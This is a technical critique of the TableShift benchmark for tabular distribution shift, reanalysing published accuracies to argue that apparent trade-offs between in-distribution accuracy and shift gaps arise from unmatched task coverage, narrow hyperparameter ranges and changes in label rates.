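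For each method and task, Gardner and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on ID validation data. They then measured its accuracy on separate ID and OOD test sets. A hospital with no labelled data from the new site could choose settings the same way, but this procedure favours ID accuracy. If a robustness method still has low ID accuracy, its search found no settings with higher accuracy on the ID validation data.

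Most results come from a single search. Gardner and colleagues repeated it with two more random seeds for five methods on three tasks and found little variation, although none of the five was a robustness method. On College Scorecard, the MLP's OOD accuracy was 84.5% in the original search and 85.9% in both repeats, so a difference of a point or two on that task may be chance.

### What the study reported

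Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues concluded that improving ID accuracy is likely to improve OOD accuracy on many tabular tasks. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears because it pools the tasks. Unemployment is easy both ID and OOD, and Hospital Readmission is hard in both. These differences between tasks would produce a positive correlation even if the methods with higher ID accuracy on each task were no more accurate OOD. Comparing methods on the same tasks avoids this problem.

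Gradient-boosted trees did best overall, and no method consistently beat them in either accuracy or robustness. To compare methods across tasks of different difficulty, Gardner and colleagues divided each method's OOD accuracy by the best OOD accuracy that any method reached on that task, then averaged the results. CatBoost scored 0.994, so it was usually at or near the top. FT-Transformer was next at 0.968, followed by XGBoost, LightGBM and SAINT at 0.964 and the plain MLP at 0.961. IRM and VREx were last, at 0.910 and 0.876.

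The third finding is the one about the trade-off. In their abstract, Gardner and colleagues wrote that robustness methods can reduce shift gaps "but at the cost of reduced ID accuracy". The body of the paper is more cautious about the first half of this, calling the evidence for smaller gaps weak, and more definite about the second. All the robustness methods, it states, tend to shrink gaps by lowering average ID accuracy and not by raising OOD accuracy. (A further finding links the size of the gap to changes in label rates.)

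The evidence for the trade-off is a chart of each method's average ID and OOD accuracy over the ten tasks with several training domains. Gardner and colleagues describe the methods as lying on two parallel lines, with the robustness methods to the left of the ordinary ones, meaning that they have less ID accuracy for the same OOD accuracy. These are some of the averages behind the chart:

| Method | Average includes ASSISTments? | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
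|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Yes | 86.2 | 79.4 | −6.8 |
| MLP | Yes | 84.5 | 77.4 | −7.1 |
| DRO | Yes | 84.3 | 77.3 | −7.0 |
| Label Group DRO | Yes | 82.9 | 75.9 | −7.0 |
| Adversarial label DRO | No | 83.4 | 79.2 | −4.2 |
| Group DRO | No | 83.2 | 79.1 | −4.1 |
| CORAL | No | 82.4 | 77.7 | −4.7 |
| DANN | No | 81.6 | 77.0 | −4.6 |
| VREx | No | 78.6 | 72.0 | −6.6 |

CORAL seems to be a clear example of the claimed trade-off. Its gap is 2.4 points smaller than the MLP's, almost entirely because its in-distribution accuracy is 2.1 points lower.

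But the second column also predicts the gap. All eleven methods whose averages include ASSISTments have gaps of at least 6.8 points, and all eight whose averages omit it have gaps of at most 6.6. Plain DRO and Label Group DRO, both robustness methods, have almost the same gaps as the MLP.

### The same nine tasks for every method

ASSISTments comes from an online tutoring system and has the widest gap in the benchmark. Its training data come from more than 700 schools, each of which is a domain. Gardner and colleagues judged it impractical to train Group DRO and the six domain generalisation methods on so many domains, and they left out adversarial label DRO because of the dataset's size. They nevertheless captioned their chart as a comparison of all models "on the same set of tasks".

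The MLP scored 93.3% ID and 58.3% OOD on ASSISTments, a gap of 35.0 points. That task alone contributes 3.5 points to the MLP's average gap over ten tasks, about half of the published 7.1. A fair comparison has to leave ASSISTments out of the MLP's average, because the other methods have no result for it. The next table does this using the published per-task accuracies. Each cell gives ID accuracy and then OOD accuracy, in per cent. The averages and gaps were calculated for this report.

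| Task | MLP | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 94.7 / 84.5 | 94.4 / 82.9 | 92.2 / 79.5 | 87.9 / 74.6 | 90.7 / 75.4 |
| ICU Mortality | 91.2 / 87.7 | 91.5 / 87.6 | 91.5 / 87.5 | 91.5 / 87.6 | 91.3 / 87.6 |
| Hospital Readmission | 64.8 / 61.2 | 63.9 / 60.0 | 62.2 / 57.1 | 59.5 / 55.0 | 58.4 / 50.6 |
| Diabetes | 87.7 / 83.2 | 87.7 / 83.2 | 87.4 / 83.2 | 87.3 / 82.6 | 87.3 / 82.6 |
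| ICU Length of Stay | 59.9 / 54.4 | 60.2 / 54.4 | 60.3 / 54.4 | 60.1 / 54.4 | 59.7 / 54.5 |
| Voting | 89.2 / 86.0 | 87.7 / 85.2 | 88.3 / 84.6 | 80.4 / 75.8 | 80.4 / 75.4 |
| Food Stamps | 84.1 / 81.5 | 84.0 / 81.7 | 81.8 / 79.3 | 81.2 / 79.5 | 80.9 / 78.0 |
| Unemployment | 97.3 / 96.0 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 96.4 / 95.0 | 96.6 / 94.8 | 87.3 / 80.0 |
| Income | 82.8 / 81.3 | 82.7 / 81.3 | 81.7 / 79.1 | 75.6 / 69.9 | 71.4 / 64.0 |
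| **Average of the nine** | **83.5 / 79.5** | **83.2 / 79.1** | **82.4 / 77.7** | **80.0 / 74.9** | **78.6 / 72.0** |
| **Gap (points)** | **−4.0** | **−4.1** | **−4.7** | **−5.1** | **−6.6** |

On the same nine tasks, the plain MLP has a smaller average gap than any of the four robustness methods in the table. It also has a smaller gap than the other three methods that need domain labels: DANN (4.6 points), MMD (5.1) and Mixup (5.6). The MLP's lead over Group DRO is too small to be meaningful, since sampling error alone gives each of these average gaps a standard error of about 0.3 points.

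On matched tasks, ID accuracy is still lower, though CORAL's loss is 1.1 points rather than the 2.1 in the published averages. OOD accuracy also falls. CORAL's published OOD average was 0.3 points above the MLP's, but on matched tasks it is 1.8 points below. CORAL's average gap between ID and OOD accuracy is therefore slightly wider than the MLP's, not smaller as in the published averages.

Omitting one task has such a large effect because ASSISTments has high ID accuracy and very low OOD accuracy. Removing it lowers the MLP's average ID accuracy by 1.0 point and raises its average OOD accuracy by 2.1 points. A method that matched the MLP's accuracy on every other task but had no result for ASSISTments would therefore appear to have a gap 3.1 points smaller and ID accuracy 1.0 point lower.

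This also explains the two parallel lines. Seventeen of the 19 methods have results on all nine tasks, and the correlation between their average ID and OOD accuracies is 0.98. A straight line fitted to the seven ordinary methods among them gives an estimate of effective robustness. Group DRO lies almost exactly on this line, and the six domain generalisation methods lie 0.3 to 2.1 points below it. The estimate is rough because it uses untransformed percentages and the line has to extend well beyond the ordinary methods to reach IRM and VREx. But it provides no evidence that Group DRO or any of the domain generalisation methods made the MLP more robust.

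The methods that don't need domain labels do slightly better. On the nine tasks, plain DRO has 83.3% ID accuracy, 79.4% OOD accuracy and a gap of 3.9 points, nearly the same as the MLP. Adversarial label DRO is similar, with 83.4% ID accuracy, 79.2% OOD accuracy and a gap of 4.2 points. Label Group DRO has the smallest gap of the four DRO methods, 3.8 points, but it is less accurate than the MLP by 1.7 points ID and 1.6 points OOD.

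The domain generalisation methods have no results on ASSISTments, where there was most to gain, so they might have closed the gap there. Gardner and colleagues ran eleven other methods on that task, including plain DRO and Label Group DRO, and all eleven had OOD accuracies between 55.1% and 59.2%.

Unequal coverage also affects the ranking of ordinary methods. SAINT and FT-Transformer have the highest published ID averages, 86.8% and 86.6%, ahead of CatBoost's 86.2%. But their averages leave out the two intensive-care tasks, which have more than a thousand features and made both networks impractically large. On one of these tasks, ICU Length of Stay, even CatBoost reached only 71.0%. On the eight tasks that the two networks covered, CatBoost leads both of them with an ID average of 87.2%. It also leads the seventeen methods on the nine matched tasks, with 85.3% ID accuracy, 81.8% OOD accuracy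 and a gap of 3.5 points. CatBoost therefore has the best OOD accuracy here, along with a smaller gap and higher ID accuracy than the MLP.

Gardner's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (2024), reprints the original claim and the chart. The chart's title refers to ten tasks, and its caption still describes the set of tasks as the same for all models. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Gardner instead summarises his results as showing that simple, standard models with low ID error are among the most robust available. The matched comparison supports that summary much better than it supports the claim about shrinking gaps.

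### Where the trade does occur

Averages can hide individual tasks on which a method does trade accuracy for a smaller gap. Comparing seven methods that need domain labels with the MLP on each of nine tasks gives 63 comparisons. Rounded to the nearest tenth of a point, the method's gap was wider than the MLP's in 50 comparisons, equal in three and smaller in ten. On College Scorecard, all seven methods had a wider gap than the MLP.

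In all ten cases with a smaller gap, ID accuracy was lower than the MLP's. OOD accuracy was higher in only three, and by no more than 0.2 points. The description that Gardner and colleagues gave of how gaps shrink is therefore accurate for the cases in which they do shrink. These are the five cases where the gap shrank by at least half a point:

| Task | Method | Change in ID accuracy | Change in OOD accuracy | Gap, MLP | Gap, method |
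|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital Readmission | Mixup | −5.9 | −4.5 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| Income | DANN | −1.3 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Food Stamps | IRM | −2.9 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| Voting | Group DRO | −1.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| ICU Length of Stay | DANN | −0.5 | +0.1 | −5.5 | −4.9 |

DANN on Income is the clearest example. It scored 81.5% on familiar regions and 81.2% on the new one, while the MLP scored 82.8% and 81.3%. The test set for familiar regions has 158,016 people, so sampling error can't explain DANN's loss of 1.3 points there. The 0.1-point difference on the new region is well within sampling error. DANN's gap was 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the MLP, because it was less accurate on familiar regions, with no improvement on the new one.

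Mixup on Hospital Readmission has the largest gap reduction in the table, but by far the worst trade-off between gap and accuracy. A hospital that chose Mixup for its smaller gap would get a model that makes 4.5 more mistakes per hundred new patients.

On Income, two robustness methods are exceptions to the rule that such methods shrink the gap only by losing ID accuracy. Plain DRO matched the MLP's 82.8% on familiar regions and reached 81.8% on the new one, half a point above the MLP. Adversarial label DRO did slightly better than the MLP on both, with 82.9% and 81.9%. These gains are small and come from one search per method.

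### Why didn't tuning prevent the loss?

Choosing a method's settings by ID accuracy should, in principle, keep the method from losing much of that accuracy. If the search includes a penalty of zero, which makes the method the same as ordinary training, that setting will be selected whenever the penalty lowers ID accuracy. The ranges that Gardner and colleagues searched did not include a penalty of zero.

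| Method | Setting | Range | How the search initially samples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Weight of the penalty | 0.1 to 100,000 | Evenly on a log scale |
| VREx | Weight of the penalty | 0.1 to 100,000 | Evenly on a log scale |
| DANN | Weight of the adversarial loss | 0.01 to 100 | Evenly on a log scale |
| CORAL | Weight of the penalty | 0.1 to 10 | Evenly on a log scale |
| MMD | Weight of the penalty | 0.1 to 10 | Evenly |
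| Mixup | Strength of blending | 0.1 to 10 | Evenly |
| Group DRO | Step size for the group weights | 0.0001 to 1 | Evenly on a log scale |

None of these ranges includes zero. For IRM and VREx, half of the initial draws have a weight above 100, at which the penalty can easily outweigh the ordinary loss. The search adapts and can move towards smaller weights, but not below 0.1. IRM and VREx also have a setting that delays the full penalty by between 1 and 10,000 training steps, so some of their runs may have had a milder penalty.

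Group DRO can come much closer to ordinary training than IRM or VREx, because with a tiny step size its group weights hardly move and it becomes ordinary training with every domain weighted equally. It lost the least ID accuracy of the seven methods, 0.3 points on average. IRM and VREx, whose ranges extend to the heaviest penalties, lost 3.5 and 4.9 points. This pattern fits the idea that part of the loss comes from forcing each method to use its penalty whether or not the penalty helps.

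On Hospital Readmission, DANN and VREx both scored 58.4% ID and 50.6% OOD, which are exactly the shares of patients in the two test sets who did not return within 30 days. On Food Stamps, both scored 80.9% ID and 78.0% OOD, again matching the shares of households with the more common label. These models almost certainly gave every case the same answer. Such a model incurs no penalty under DANN or VREx, so a heavy penalty can push training towards this outcome. But the ranges don't explain everything, because DANN's goes down to 0.01, where one would expect something close to an ordinary MLP, which reached 64.8% on Hospital Readmission. Unstable adversarial training is another possible cause, since DANN trains two networks against each other and has several more settings to get right within the same 100 trials.

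Gardner and colleagues took the ranges for the domain generalisation methods from earlier work on images, because they knew of no previous use of these methods on tables. The study therefore tested the methods with settings designed for a different kind of data. Adding a penalty of zero to each range would make the comparison fairer. If models were then selected by ID accuracy, most of the ID loss would probably disappear, along with any apparent trade-off caused only by a badly chosen penalty.

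### Group DRO with stronger networks

All the robustness methods in the main study used an MLP, so they might have worked better with a stronger network. To test this, Gardner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they trained three of the stronger networks (FT-Transformer, NODE and ResNet) on five tasks, once with ordinary training and once with Group DRO. They chose Group DRO because it had the best OOD score among the methods that change the training objective.

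According to the study's task list, two of the five tasks, Childhood Lead and Hypertension, have only one training domain. With a single domain, the worst group is the whole training set, so Group DRO over domains should be the same as ordinary training. The accuracies were identical on Childhood Lead. On Hypertension they differed by up to 1.8 points, only slightly more than some of the ordinary methods varied between seeds. The other three tasks are the informative ones. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with Group DRO.

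| Network | College Scorecard | Food Stamps | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 85.9 → 81.5 | 81.6 → 79.5 | 85.5 → 85.8 |
| NODE | 84.4 → 83.5 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 85.1 → 86.0 |
| ResNet | 85.4 → 82.4 | 82.0 → 81.8 | 83.6 → 84.7 |

Group DRO lowered OOD accuracy for all three networks on College Scorecard, made little difference to two of them on Food Stamps, and raised it slightly on Voting. The Voting test set has only 2,772 people, and the confidence intervals overlap for every network. The largest drop was FT-Transformer's 4.4 points on College Scorecard, where its gap widened from 8.9 points to 12.0. Chance accounts for part of that drop, because two repeats of ordinary training gave 85.0% and 83.0%.

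Gardner and colleagues found little or no evidence of a benefit, and suggested that Group DRO may mainly improve weak models such as the MLP. That suggestion is based on the unmatched averages, where Group DRO has 79.1% OOD accuracy and the MLP has 77.4%. On the nine shared tasks, the MLP has 79.5%. Its score relative to the best method on each task also rises from 0.961 to 0.967, above Group DRO's 0.962. The matched averages therefore show no improvement over the MLP, and don't support the idea that Group DRO helps weak networks more than stronger ones.

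### Newer models on TableShift tasks

Since 2023, a new kind of tabular model has become a serious rival to gradient-boosted trees. One example is TabPFN v2, a transformer trained on many synthetic tables. A user gives it a whole labelled table and some new rows, and it predicts the labels of the new rows without further training.

In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared TabPFN v2 with six other models under distribution shift. Three of their nine datasets came from TableShift (College Scorecard, Hospital Readmission and Diabetes). The other six were settings from another benchmark, WhyShift, such as predicting incomes in Puerto Rico with a model trained on data from California. They ranked the seven models on accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC, and averaged the ranks. CatBoost came first with an average rank of 2.00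 and XGBoost second with 2.25. TabPFN v2 tied with two neural networks for third at 4.25, and the plain MLP was last at 6.00.

This agrees with the lead trees had in the original study, although it isn't quite a fair test of TabPFN v2. Cheng and colleagues recommend TabPFN v2 for small datasets and give its limit as 10,000 examples, but their training sets from the three TableShift tasks have between 19,000 and 44,000 rows, even after they cut the data down. Their OOD results are also averages over all nine datasets, so they don't show how the models compare on the TableShift tasks alone.

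They do report ID results for each task, and these show how accuracy can be misleading. On Diabetes, TabPFN v2 had an accuracy of 87.5%, slightly above CatBoost's 87.4%. But its balanced accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 55.7% for CatBoost and 50% for a model that gives everyone the same answer. TabPFN v2 identified hardly any of the people with diabetes, and its accuracy was high mainly because most people don't have the disease.

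*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison to nine pretrained models, including four versions of TabPFN, on HELOC, Voting and Childhood Lead. All nine did worse under shift, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.060, and their ID and OOD performance were related in the same way that earlier studies had found for classical models. If those are gaps in accuracy, they are far smaller than TableShift's on HELOC, where even CatBoost lost 14.5 points. If they are gaps in a metric such as ROC-AUC, which ignores the classification threshold, they could be much smaller even if the models' decisions were equally poor. Neither evaluation compared a robustness method with ordinary training of the same network, so the 2023 results remain the main evidence from TableShift on whether such methods trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy.

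## How much of a gap can come from a change in label rates?

If a model gives every case the same answer, its accuracy equals the share of cases with that label. When that share changes, its accuracy changes by the same amount, so the model can have a wide shift gap even though it has learned nothing that could fail to transfer. The scores of several TableShift models fit this description, and Gardner and colleagues report that wider gaps on their benchmark are associated with larger changes in label rates. For yes-or-no tasks, simple algebra shows how much of a gap the label rate can produce.

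### Splitting accuracy by label

Let r be the share of positive examples in the familiar data. Let s be the model's sensitivity, the share of positive examples that it gets right, and t its specificity, the share of negative examples that it gets right. Primes mark the same quantities in the new domain. Then

$$\text{ID} = r s + (1-r)\,t, \qquad \text{OOD} = r' s' + (1-r')\,t'.$$

Now add and subtract r's + (1−r')t, the accuracy that the model would have at the new label rate if it were exactly as good on each label as before. The gap becomes

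$$\text{OOD} - \text{ID} = r'(s'-s) + (1-r')(t'-t) + (r'-r)(s-t).$$

The terms with s' − s and t' − t measure how much worse the model has become on positive and on negative examples. The label-rate part, (r' − r)(s − t), would remain even if the model were as accurate as before on each label.

Suppose a test catches 60% of sick patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 91.5% at a hospital where 10% of patients are sick and 84.5% at one where 30% are. The label-rate part accounts for the whole gap of −7 points, since 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.95) = −0.07. The label-rate part is zero when s = t, so a test that was right about 90% of both sick and healthy patients would score 90% at both hospitals. The label-rate part is largest for a model that always gives the same answer. If that answer is "negative", then s = 0 and t = 1, so the gap is −(r' − r).

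Another way to split the same gap is to weight the changes in sensitivity and specificity by the old label rate and use s' − t' in the last term. The parts still sum to the gap, but the label-rate part is different whenever s − t has changed. In the version above, the label-rate part is how much accuracy would change if the label rate changed but the model's performance on each label did not.

Most studies publish accuracy without sensitivity and specificity. Even so, ID accuracy limits the label-rate part. Write a for ID accuracy, m for the old share of whichever label becomes more common, and m' for its new share. In the worst case, all the model's errors fall on that label. If the label then becomes twice as common, so do the errors, which gives

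$$\text{largest possible loss} = (1-a)\,\frac{m'-m}{m}.$$

If a label grows from 20% to 40% of cases, a model with 95% ID accuracy can lose at most 5 points from that change alone, while a model that always gives the other answer loses 20. The formula holds for any model with ID accuracy at least as high as that of always giving the other answer. An accurate model makes few errors for a change in label rates to multiply, so a wide gap in such a model must come mostly from other causes.

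### What TableShift's label rates allow

The next table applies this to all fifteen tasks, using the label rates and CatBoost accuracies that Gardner and colleagues published. The last three columns are calculated from those figures and are in percentage points. "Constant answer" means always giving the label that is more common in the familiar data.

| Task | Positive, ID (%) | Positive, OOD (%) | Gap of a constant answer | CatBoost's gap | Largest possible label-rate part for CatBoost |
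|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Insurance | 22.4 | 63.6 | −41.2 | −12.4 | −34.2 |
| HELOC | 25.5 | 56.9 | −31.4 | −14.5 | −30.6 |
| ASSISTments | 69.5 | 43.7 | −25.8 | −35.9 | −4.8 |
| College Scorecard | 12.7 | 31.1 | −18.4 | −7.2 | −6.2 |
| Hypertension | 40.2 | 58.4 | −18.2 | −7.1 | −14.9 |
| Hospital Readmission | 41.6 | 49.4 | −7.8 | −4.1 | −6.4 |
| Income | 32.1 | 39.8 | −7.7 | −1.8 | −4.0 |
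| Sepsis | 1.2 | 7.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| ICU Length of Stay | 39.8 | 45.6 | −5.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 |
| Childhood Lead | 2.9 | 8.0 | −5.1 | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Voting | 80.4 | 75.4 | −5.0 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| Diabetes | 12.7 | 17.4 | −4.7 | −4.4 | −4.6 |
| ICU Mortality | 8.5 | 12.4 | −3.9 | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| Food Stamps | 19.1 | 22.0 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −2.3 |
| Unemployment | 3.4 | 5.2 | −1.8 | −1.1 | −1.4 |

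On eleven of the fifteen tasks, the change in label rate could in principle account for CatBoost's whole gap. On College Scorecard, ICU Mortality and Food Stamps, the gap slightly exceeds the limit, by amounts that sampling error could explain. ASSISTments is the clear exception. The share of correct student answers falls by 25.8 points, but CatBoost was wrong on only 5.7% of answers at familiar schools, so the change in label rate could account for at most 4.8 of the 35.9 points it lost. Even under the alternative split, which uses the new sensitivity and specificity, the limit is about 19 points. Most of this gap, the widest for any tree model in the benchmark, therefore reflects worse performance on answers with the same label.

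In all fifteen tasks, the label that is rarer in the familiar data is more common in the new domain. Models tend to be more accurate on the label they saw more often, so each of these changes pushes accuracy down. If the label rates had moved the other way, the same models could have gained accuracy in the new domain without becoming more robust.

In HELOC, the positive label marks borrowers who fell at least 90 days behind on payments, and its share rises from 25.5% among familiar borrowers to 56.9% among new ones. Always answering "negative" therefore scores 74.5% on familiar borrowers and 43.1% on new ones, a gap of 31.4 points. Eight of the twelve methods that ran on this task have exactly these scores, including XGBoost, FT-Transformer, NODE and SAINT. CatBoost scored slightly lower on familiar borrowers, at 72.7%, but reached 58.2% on new ones. The familiar test set has only 278 borrowers,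 so CatBoost got five fewer right than XGBoost there. On the 6,914 new borrowers, it was 15.1 points more accurate. Anyone who chose between the two by accuracy on familiar borrowers alone would have picked XGBoost, which was much less accurate on new ones.

The same change in label rate can affect two models very differently. On Hypertension, the share of people with high blood pressure rises by 18.2 points under the shift. Plain DRO's accuracy fell by the same 18.2 points, from 59.8% to 41.6%, both the scores of a model that always predicts "no". LightGBM's accuracy fell by 4.4 points, from 67.8% to 63.4%.

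We can't tell from LightGBM's two accuracy scores how much of its 4.4-point drop came from the change in label rates. The whole drop would come from that change if the model correctly classified 53.3% of people with high blood pressure and 77.5% of people without it in both domains, but none of it would if accuracy fell from 67.8% to 63.4% within each group. Readers can distinguish these cases only if a study publishes sensitivity and specificity for each domain, or the counts used to calculate them.

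Cheng and colleagues measured CatBoost's balanced accuracy on Diabetes at 55.7%. Combined with their accuracy figure and TableShift's label rate, this implies a sensitivity of about 13% and a specificity of about 98%. A model with those rates would lose 4.0 points of accuracy when the diabetes rate rises by 4.7 points, which is most of the 4.4 points that CatBoost lost in the original study. The estimate is rough because Cheng and colleagues used a smaller sample, but it suggests that the Diabetes gap comes mainly from the change in the diabetes rate.

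The accuracies on Sepsis and Childhood Lead suggest the same thing. Gardner and colleagues list baseline gaps of 6.1 and 5.1 points for tuned tree models, and a constant answer would lose 6.3 and 5.1 points, respectively. But a close match doesn't by itself show that a model ignores its inputs. On Food Stamps, the baseline gap is also within about half a point of the constant answer's, yet CatBoost is four points more accurate than a constant answer on familiar data, so it does use its inputs.

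### Scores that match a constant answer

Of the 237 pairs of ID and OOD accuracy in the TableShift results, 60 match the scores from always giving the same answer, to the nearest tenth of a point. These 60 pairs are spread over most of the tasks.

| Task | Methods whose scores match | Methods with results |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood Lead | 12 | 12 |
| Sepsis | 11 | 12 |
| ICU Mortality | 11 | 17 |
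| HELOC | 8 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 5 | 19 |
| ICU Length of Stay | 4 | 17 |
| Food Stamps | 2 | 19 |
| Hospital Readmission | 2 | 19 |
| Unemployment | 2 | 19 |
| Voting | 1 | 19 |
| Hypertension | 1 | 12 |
| Public Health Insurance | 1 | 11 |

Matching scores suggest constant predictions but don't prove them. A model that finds ten sepsis cases and raises ten false alarms has the same accuracy as one that never predicts sepsis. On Childhood Lead, the confidence intervals for CatBoost and XGBoost start a tenth of a point lower than those of the other ten methods. These two models must therefore have a slightly different number of correct answers, so their predictions can't be identical to the rest. The evidence for constant predictions is strongest where the test sets are large and the label is common. On Hypertension, DRO's accuracy matches that of the constant answer on both 27,052 familiar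 people and 518,622 new ones, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

When positive examples are rare, choosing settings by ID accuracy can select a model that never predicts the positive class. A model that never predicts sepsis is right 98.8% of the time on familiar patients, and the search will discard any setting that adds more false alarms than it catches additional cases. Such a model is useless for finding sepsis, and its shift gap measures only how much more common sepsis is among patients who stay longer.

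Some of these matches are in comparisons of robustness methods. The seven methods that need domain labels have 63 results on the nine tasks they share with the plain MLP, and 20 of those results match a constant answer. On ICU Mortality, for example, IRM, Group DRO and Mixup all scored 91.5% and 87.6%. Predicting that every patient will survive gives the same 3.9-point gap, so the gap doesn't show how well these methods handle distribution shift.

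Label Group DRO, a method meant to guard against changes in label rates, has the widest gap in the benchmark. It minimises the loss of whichever label fares worse, which should bring sensitivity and specificity closer together and so shrink the label-rate part of the gap. On Public Health Insurance, however, it scored 77.6% on people without disabilities and 36.4% on people with disabilities, a gap of 41.2 points, compared with 19.6 points for the plain MLP. A model that always predicts no public insurance gets the same scores as Label Group DRO. One possible cause is that a model which gives everyone a probability of about one half has nearly the same loss on both labels. If those probabilities all fall just below one half, the model predicts "no" for everyone.

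### What the reported correlations can support

Gardner and colleagues measure label change by the squared difference between the two label rates, so Public Health Insurance has a score of 0.412² = 0.170. Across methods and tasks, they report a correlation between this score and the size of the gap, with values from 0.70 to 0.73 in different parts of the paper. They also fit a linear regression that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and the label-change score. It explains more than 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy, with R² reported as 0.993 in one place and 0.996 in another.

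The R² is probably that high because of how it was defined, so it is weak evidence that other kinds of shift explain almost nothing. The usual R² compares a regression's squared errors with those from predicting the average every time. An "uncentred" R², which some statistical software reports when a regression has no intercept, compares them with the squared errors from predicting zero every time. No model's OOD accuracy is close to zero, so almost any guess has much smaller errors than predicting zero and gets a high uncentred R².

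Arithmetic on XGBoost's fifteen tasks shows the size of the difference:

| Prediction of XGBoost's OOD accuracy | Usual R² | Uncentred R² |
|---|---|---|
| The same value, 75.7%, for every task | 0 | 0.96 |
| ID accuracy and label-change score | 0.77 | 0.99 |

With ID accuracy alone, the usual R² is 0.58, so adding the label-change score improves the prediction considerably. But about a quarter of the variance is still unexplained, and the model is fit to only fifteen points.

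The correlation of 0.7 is also less certain than it would be with 237 independent results, because all the methods on one task share a single label change. The 19 models on Diabetes, for example, are not 19 independent tests of whether label changes matter. If all 237 results were independent, a correlation of 0.71 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.77. With fifteen independent tasks, the interval would be about 0.31 to 0.90. Even fifteen overstates the number of independent tasks, because four come from the same census survey, two from the same telephone survey and two from the same intensive-care records.

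Much of the correlation depends on a few tasks. For the tuned tree models, it falls from 0.64 over all fifteen tasks to 0.12 without Public Health Insurance, HELOC, ASSISTments and College Scorecard, the four that Gardner and colleagues single out for their large label changes. Some drop is expected because removing these tasks narrows the range of label changes. But ASSISTments, which has the widest gap of the four, is also the task where the label rate can explain the smallest share of CatBoost's gap. It still raises the correlation because its label change and gap are both large.

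The published label-change scores for Diabetes and Hypertension appear to be swapped. They are 0.0332 for Diabetes and 0.0022 for Hypertension, but the published label rates give 0.0022 and 0.0331. This makes little difference to the correlation for the tree models, because their gaps on the two tasks are almost equal, at 4.5 and 4.4 points.

Gardner and colleagues preferred splits with wide gaps, which probably strengthened the link as well. When the rarer label becomes more common, accuracy falls even if the model transfers perfectly, so selecting splits by their accuracy gap favours those with this change. For example, the sepsis data come from two hospitals, and the tuned tree models had no gap when one hospital was held out. Splitting the patients instead by whether they had spent more than 47 hours in intensive care raised the sepsis rate from 1.2% to 7.5% and produced a gap of 6.1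 points, so this split was used in the benchmark.

For HELOC, Gardner and colleagues split borrowers by an outside service's credit-risk score, which is itself a prediction of the label. They trained on borrowers with high scores and held out those with low scores. If the score predicts default at all well, the held-out borrowers must default more often. Banks face similar shifts, for example when they start lending to riskier customers. But a benchmark with several such splits can't show how common large changes in label rates are in practice.

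By contrast, Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the gap and their measures of covariate shift and concept shift. They describe these measures as approximate, and there are reasons to doubt that either could have revealed one. The measure of concept shift compares a network's internal activations on familiar and new inputs. It doesn't use the new labels, so it can detect a change in how labels depend on inputs only if the inputs change too. On both measures, the two intensive-care tasks have values in the tens of billions, while no other task exceeds 14 million, so any correlation across tasks mostly compares those two with the other thirteen. Changes in label rates are far easier to measure, and this alone could make them look like the only kind of shift that matters.

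The size of an input shift is a poor guide to the size of the gap, because inputs can change a lot with little effect on accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shifts in pretrained tabular models, lists four datasets whose inputs change markedly but where accuracy does not fall enough to meet the paper's threshold for harm. One covers the readmission of diabetic patients. Five standard detectors could tell familiar inputs from new ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.9 on all four datasets. Accuracy depends only on the share of cases that the model gets wrong. If the new domain has a very different mix of the cases that the model gets right, but about the same share of errors, a detector will find a large shift and accuracy will hardly change.

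### Why pure label shift leaves the ROC curve unchanged

The reason that ROC-AUC ignores the label rate lies in the ROC curve. For a model that answers "yes" when its score exceeds a threshold τ, the curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold, where

$$s(\tau) = P(\text{score} > \tau \mid y=1), \qquad t(\tau) = P(\text{score} \le \tau \mid y=0).$$

Each of these probabilities concerns examples with only one label. Under pure label shift, p(x given y) stays the same, so the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same at every threshold, and so do the ROC curve and the area under it (ROC-AUC).

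*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a finite dataset, ROC-AUC equals the value it would have if the data were reweighted so that half the examples were positive. ROC-AUC therefore doesn't depend on the original label rate. The paper also concludes that directly comparing accuracies is generally not meaningful when the samples have different label rates.

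The model's probabilities, however, do go out of date. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, constructs artificial label shifts by giving every example a weight a(y) that depends only on its label. Writing p₀ for the original distribution, the new chance of each label given the inputs is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto a(y)\,p_0(y \mid x).$$

To turn HELOC's old label rate into its new one, positive examples need 3.86 times the weight of negative ones. If this were a pure label shift, a borrower with a 30% chance of falling behind among the familiar borrowers would have a 62% chance among the new ones. A model that still uses the old probabilities and a threshold of one half would answer "no" for this borrower, when "yes" has become the better answer. (Correcting the probabilities for the new label rate can recover some of the lost accuracy.)

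A true change in ROC-AUC between two domains therefore rules out pure label shift. If ROC-AUC stays the same, pure label shift is possible but not established, because the score distributions can change without changing ROC-AUC.

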